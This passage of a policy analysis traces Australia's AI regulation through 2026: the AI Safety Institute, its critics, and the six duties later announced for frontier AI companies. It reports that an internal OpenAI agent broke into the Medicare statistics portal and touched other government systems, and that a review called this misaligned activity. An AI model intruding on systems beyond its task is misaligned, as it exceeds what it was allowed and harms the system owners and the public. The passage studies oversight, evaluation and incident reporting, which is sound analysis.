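General-purpose models are also missing from the chapter. The government named frontier AI once, when it promised to take "decisive action" where necessary as "frontier AI systems emerge". It described artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, as a "future prospect" that national security agencies would address with their foreign counterparts. The government did not discuss catastrophic risk as such. It came closest when it wrote that AI could create "new and unknown threats" to national security and mentioned a group of agencies working on AI and synthetic biology. It would handle a major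 AI incident under its general crisis management framework.

In January 2024 the government had found that the regulatory framework did not sufficiently address frontier models. It now wrote that Australia had "strong protections in place to address many risks". In the meantime it had reviewed several areas of law. The Treasury found that consumers had the same protections for AI products as for other products, and the medicines regulator found its legislation "largely appropriate". These reviews support relying on existing law for consumer protection and medical devices. But the government cited no review of whether existing law could prevent the release of a dangerous model, and it had neither withdrawn its finding on frontier models nor provided evidence against it.

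### How existing law would apply to a frontier developer

A technology-neutral law deals with an outcome, whatever tool somebody used to cause it. In 2024, for instance, Parliament amended the criminal code so that sharing sexual images of people without their consent is an offence whether the images are real or AI-generated. The offence will still apply when the software changes, and nobody has to decide what counts as AI.

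This approach works less well when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose a foreign company releases a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. After an attack, the attacker would have committed a serious crime and the developer might be sued, but the victims would have to show that the model caused their injuries, which the commission had warned the opacity of AI systems could make harder. Nothing the government listed in the plan would have required the developer to look for this capability before release, whereas guardrail 4 would have.

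### The AI Safety Institute

In May 2024, well before the plan, Australia was among the countries that committed in Seoul to "create or expand" AI safety institutes. Medianet (2024) reported that by August Husic had not said how Australia would respond. Witnesses at the Senate inquiry pressed for an institute. Good Ancestors' *Commonwealth Senate inquiry on adopting AI* outlines a body that would evaluate advanced AI systems, promote research on frontier safety and work with its foreign counterparts. Australian Manufacturing's *AI experts urge creation of National AI Safety Institute* reports that Microsoft's Lee Hickin also wanted Australia to join the international network of institutes.

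The government announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2025, a week before the plan. Ayres and Charlton's joint release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, described a "hub of AI safety expertise" that would assess new capabilities, publish research and advise on changes to legislation. The plan divides the institute's work into "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how developers build and train it, and "downstream" harms, which people experience when somebody uses an AI system. The institute would do its own technical work on upstream risks, but for downstream harms it would mostly share information and help existing regulators.

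This made part of the government clearly responsible for examining models for the first time. But the government did not announce any power for the institute to compel access to them. In its April 2026 reply to the Senate committee, the government said the institute "will not be a regulator" (Australian Government 2026). Ayres and Charlton wrote that it would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", but under the plan it would do this by advising existing regulators.

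The institute can therefore test any model that the public can use. It needs the developer's agreement to examine a model before release or without its safeguards. Testers who see only the public version may find that it refuses a dangerous request without learning whether the underlying model could have answered it. If they find a serious problem, they can warn ministers, regulators and the company, but cannot stop the release themselves.

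Funding is another limit. AAP's *AI on a budget*, a report on a Senate hearing, puts the institute's budget at $29.9 million over four years, with $3.5 million in the first. The government's April reply gives $29.8 million, and $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. AAP compares this with $120 million a year for Britain's institute and $50 million over five years for Canada's. The Australian institute would average about $7.5 million a year, a sixteenth of Britain's funding but three-quarters of Canada's. The independent senator David Pocock called the government "out of step with most Australians", while Ayres defended the institute as able to protect Australians.

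### Critics concerned with everyday harms

Most of the plan's critics were worried about harms that AI was already causing or would soon cause. When the Productivity Commission first recommended a pause, Digital Rights Watch accused it of having "swallowed the AI marketing hype" and said most Australians wanted protection from unfair and unaccountable systems (*Productivity Commission promotes big tech's regulatory agenda over the rights of Australians*, 2025). In February 2026, after the government had scrapped its own plan for a permanent advisory body of AI experts, Toby Walsh warned that the lack of guardrails put young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech".

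Bello y Villarino and Fraser reported that warning in March 2026, in an article whose headline describes the official safety plan as not "much more than a single dot point". They meant Action 7, on mitigating harms. The headline understates the chapter, which has two other actions and a long list of reviews and reforms, but their legal criticism is more substantial. AI systems are complex, partly autonomous and hard to explain, so it is hard to establish who is responsible when they cause harm. The government had identified this problem years earlier and, in their view, had not dealt with it systematically. Australian courts had heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. Bello y Villarino and Fraser also counted at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory federal and state policies on the use of AI within government alone.

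Both sides said they wanted certainty. Charlton had called regulatory certainty "one of the important insurance policies we have", and the Productivity Commission argued that new AI laws would reduce it, because courts would have to interpret them and they might overlap with existing rules. Westpac made a similar point about banks, which already follow extensive rules that often apply to AI. Bello y Villarino and Fraser replied, in effect, that existing laws are also uncertain when they haven't been tested on AI. Westpac is probably right about banking, which has an active regulator and detailed rules. The scholars' argument is stronger where individuals would have to bring test cases at their own expense against companies that hold most of the evidence.

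### Critics concerned with catastrophic risk

People worried about catastrophic risk were more positive about the institute, since many of them had campaigned for one. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space, had recommended an institute to the Senate inquiry and was "very glad" to see the government set one up. But he wrote in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that the government had ignored "the two most important risk categories of this technology" and did not understand the risks.

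Jay was criticising the Australian Government's April 2026 reply, which came more than a year after the committee reported. The government answered the recommendations in groups and did not say whether it accepted each one. It responded to the calls for an AI Act and for listing general-purpose models as high-risk by pointing to existing privacy, consumer, workplace and online safety law. It said that the institute would monitor and test frontier models and that AI could create new national security risks, but it proposed no duty on developers to reduce severe risks and did not discuss loss of control.

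The government defended its position by saying it could act later. It had written in the plan that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary, and it repeated in April that it was considering where new frontier capabilities might require further action. It did not say what evidence would lead it to act. *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Prime Minister announced mandatory safeguards and a new regulator in November 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI companies.

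## 2026: binding duties are announced for frontier AI companies

In its reply to the Senate in April 2026, the Australian Government still said that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. By November it had promised a new AI law, a new regulator and binding duties for companies that build frontier models. Most of the change came from the Prime Minister's office and department, with much less from the Department of Industry.

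### The July speech and the Office of AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set out the new direction at the University of Sydney on 15 July. *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?* (Matulionyte, 2026) quotes him calling AI "a bigger challenge and a bigger opportunity than social media". The government would write a set of Australian Standards for AI and intends to put them into law. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the standards would build on the government's existing expectations of data centres. They are separate from the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024.

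Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* led with energy rules for data centres and payment for Australian artists, not the safety of frontier models. Albanese also warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", which is a worry about who controls AI more than about what a model might do. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* reports that he said training AI on Australian works without the artist's control amounted to theft, but that he gave no details of how the new copyright arrangement would work. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the government would also treat AI as a "critical and urgent innovation priority" for defence.

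Responsibility also shifted within the government on the day of the speech. A new Office of AI opened in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), the central department that serves the Prime Minister. The office is to coordinate the design of the standards and AI work across government. In 2024 the Department of Industry had described that coordinating role as its own. The July release still carried the names of the department's ministers, Ayres and Charlton.

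State and territory leaders later discussed the planned laws with Albanese, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet* repeats the aim of national laws by early 2027. Parliament opened its own inquiry on 20 August, when both Houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In *From patchwork to playbook*, the lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) expected the committee's recommendations to influence regulation for years.

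### Five priorities for consumer safety

On 20 July, five days after the speech, several ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. The Lawyer Mag's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* names five areas:

- consumer protection
- a digital duty of care, which would make online services take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm
- privacy
- workplace safety
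- automated decision-making

The five priorities protect people who buy AI products, work alongside AI or receive a decision from it, and none concerns frontier models. A duty of care might make a chatbot company protect a teenager who uses its service, for example, but it is unlikely to reveal whether an unreleased model can help someone make a weapon. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) describes the priorities as speeding up work already under way, so they fitted the National AI Plan's reliance on existing regulators. The frontier duties came later, as part of the new standards.

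### The Medicare portal incident

When Albanese spoke in July, an AI agent built by the American company OpenAI had already broken into an Australian government system, but nobody in the government knew. The agent had entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal that publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which delivers Medicare and welfare payments, runs the portal.

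The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal.

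| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
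| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AISI and the national cyber security officials have been told |
| Late September | Albanese discloses the incident in New York |

Some reports date the breach to 18 June. It happened before dawn on the 19th in eastern Australia, when it was still the 18th in the United States.

The agent retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It said there was no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, other personal information or passwords. Albanese called the consequences for personal privacy "minor". The agent's activity also extended to three other government systems, which Hollingworth (2026) described in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* as potentially compromised.

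Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he objected to the late disclosure as well as the breach. *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents, reports that OpenAI apologised on 29 September and said it should have handled its response better. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to the parliamentary inquiry too.

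The incident did little damage, but it is a strong example of why governments might regulate models as well as their uses. No Australian business had deployed the agent, so rules for deployers would not have applied. OpenAI had not released it either, so a test required only before public release might have come too late. The incident was also a small loss of control under the department's 2024 definition.

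### The rapid review

The government ordered a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, describes the agent's behaviour as "mis-aligned activity", meaning that the model acted in ways its developer did not intend. PM&C led the review, working with the AISI, Services Australia and the government's cyber security bodies. They were to examine whether existing law deters such incidents, what AI companies should have to report, and how agencies pass warnings to one another.

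On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not release the report or its findings, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Nobody outside government can check his claim against the report. The tabled emails show one weakness. The Prime Minister's office and the AISI did not hear of OpenAI's message until nine days after it was sent, a delay that a new duty on companies would not fix.

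Two of the three recommendations that directly concern model developers deal with incident reporting. Recommendation 3 is that the government consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, within a set time. Recommendation 4 is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports, including reports of near misses. One option is legal protection for companies that make such reports, similar to the existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyber attacks.

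Under Recommendation 8, officials are to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence. The offence would apply to a company that is responsible for developing a model that causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Many serious crimes require proof of what a person knew or intended, which is difficult when an AI agent did the harmful act without being told to. The new offence would depend instead on the company's precautions. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said a company should never be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

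Recommendations 4 and 8 are in tension. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report a near miss, but generous protection for disclosures could make a serious offence harder to prove. The government will have to decide which information prosecutors can use. For now, the published recommendations create no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

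### The six duties

Albanese announced the frontier duties on the same day. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) gives the government's definition of a frontier AI company as a developer of the most technologically advanced models. The duties would apply to all such companies operating in Australia. They would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment
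2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. rapidly notify the Australian Government of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of their models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The definition avoids a fixed compute threshold, but a company could not tell from it whether its second-best model counts, or whether a rival's progress has taken it out of the category. It is also unclear what "operating in Australia" means for a developer that has no local office and lets anyone download its model. The June incident shows another gap, because an agent can reach an Australian server from anywhere, even if its developer does no business in the country.

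The first duty most clearly fits the incident, since "every stage of development" would include an internal agent that the company is still testing. Security here could mean stopping outsiders from stealing a model or stopping the model from getting into other people's systems, and the legislation will need to cover both.

OpenAI notified Services Australia 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before its security team recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. If the law had required companies to report incidents within three days of discovering them, the government would have heard by mid-August at the latest, but the time before discovery would have been no shorter. To shorten that, the law would also have to make companies monitor what their agents do, perhaps as part of the security controls.

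Independent evaluation could end the AISI's reliance on developers' permission, but the benefit depends on how much access evaluators get. If companies only have to give them access to finished public products, evaluators would not see models like the one that entered the portal.

The duty to publish a framework would turn a common voluntary practice into a legal requirement. In these frameworks, companies explain how they look for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. Publication lets outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its promises. But if companies write their own frameworks, they can choose undemanding ones unless the regulator can reject them. The sixth duty might help, since the government could raise the minimum as testing improves.

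### The regulator, the penalties and the timetable

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the duties. Albanese said it would be able to impose "significant penalties", but the government has not given amounts. Separately, officials have so far agreed only to consider options for criminal offences.

None of this is law yet. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) says in its headline that Australia "legislates" the six obligations, but its summary says that the government expects legislation in early 2027. EconoTimes reported on 10 November that the government had not set a date for introducing the bill, and on 1 December Information Age still placed the legislation in 2027. New privacy rules take effect on 10 December 2026, but under an Act that Parliament passed in 2024.

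Sources word the commitment differently. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that the standards "will require" companies to do these things, while Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, writes that the government "would consider" the six obligations. The decision to legislate looks firm, but the exact duties could still change.

### What the department keeps

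The Department of Industry keeps the technical work. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), officials said the AISI, which sits within the department, would carry out the independent assessments of models. The Office of AI would coordinate the standards, and the regulator would enforce them.

One argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies may speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. Another is that the institute can keep working with foreign institutes that are not regulators either. But the arrangement only works if the regulator can act on the institute's results. If the institute found that a model could help someone attack a power grid, the law would have to specify who could order the company to fix it, and whether the company could keep selling the model in the meantime.

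The AISI was already testing models by July, according to Charlton, and it took part in the rapid review in the spring. Assessing every frontier company's models would be a much larger task, and the institute has a small budget. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set clear requirements for the skills of those who test models and investigate incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The question is fair because a regulator needs skilled staff to make much use of a legal right to examine models.

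### How the plan differs from the 2024 proposal

| | September 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Trigger | A high-risk use, or any general-purpose model | Developing the most technologically advanced models |
| Duties | Ten guardrails, including testing, human oversight, ways to challenge decisions, and certification | Six duties on security, serious risks, incidents, evaluation, published frameworks and updated standards |
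| Enforcement | Undecided; a new regulator was part of one of three legal options | A new AI safety regulator with "significant penalties"; criminal offences under consideration |
| Status | Dropped by December 2025 | Announced; bill expected in 2027 |

The new plan is much narrower. A university that adapts a small open model would have no duties under it, which addresses the most common complaint about the 2024 scope. Companies that use AI to screen job applicants or assess loans would also fall outside it, so only existing law and the July priorities would cover them.

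This is close to the division that Gradient Institute recommended in 2023, although none of the six duties requires proof of safety before release, as the institute wanted. The plan also departs from the Productivity Commission's advice of a year earlier.

### Security breaches or catastrophic risk

A cyber incident prompted the announcement, and ministers talked mostly about cyber security. They had other reasons to worry about it, as several government websites had gone offline for urgent repairs in October after security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Burke wanted the government to use the same technology to find vulnerabilities first. The Straits Times linked the new rules to wider unease about hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic.

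The duties could still reach further than that. "Serious risks" could easily include help with biological weapons or an AI system that escapes human control, and independent evaluators could test for both. The duties' reach depends on how Parliament defines "serious risks" and what a company must do when it finds one. If a company can "manage" a risk by describing it in a published framework and releasing the model anyway, the law would do little to prevent a catastrophe, which was also a weakness of the 2024 proposal.

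Toby Walsh, who had criticised the government's earlier plans as too weak, told the Guardian that the people running AI companies should be criminally liable, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". Several Australian AI experts had wanted OpenAI prosecuted over the portal, but the company will not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

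Walsh is probably right that a modest fixed fine would mean little to the largest companies, though a penalty that grew with revenue, or an order to stop supplying a model in Australia, would be harder to ignore. Criminal liability might make executives more careful. But like a fine for harm already done, it comes too late for the gravest risks, so evaluation and reports of near misses are stronger reasons for the new law. The portal breach served as a warning and did Australia very little harm, but there might be no such warning before a model helped someone release a pathogen.
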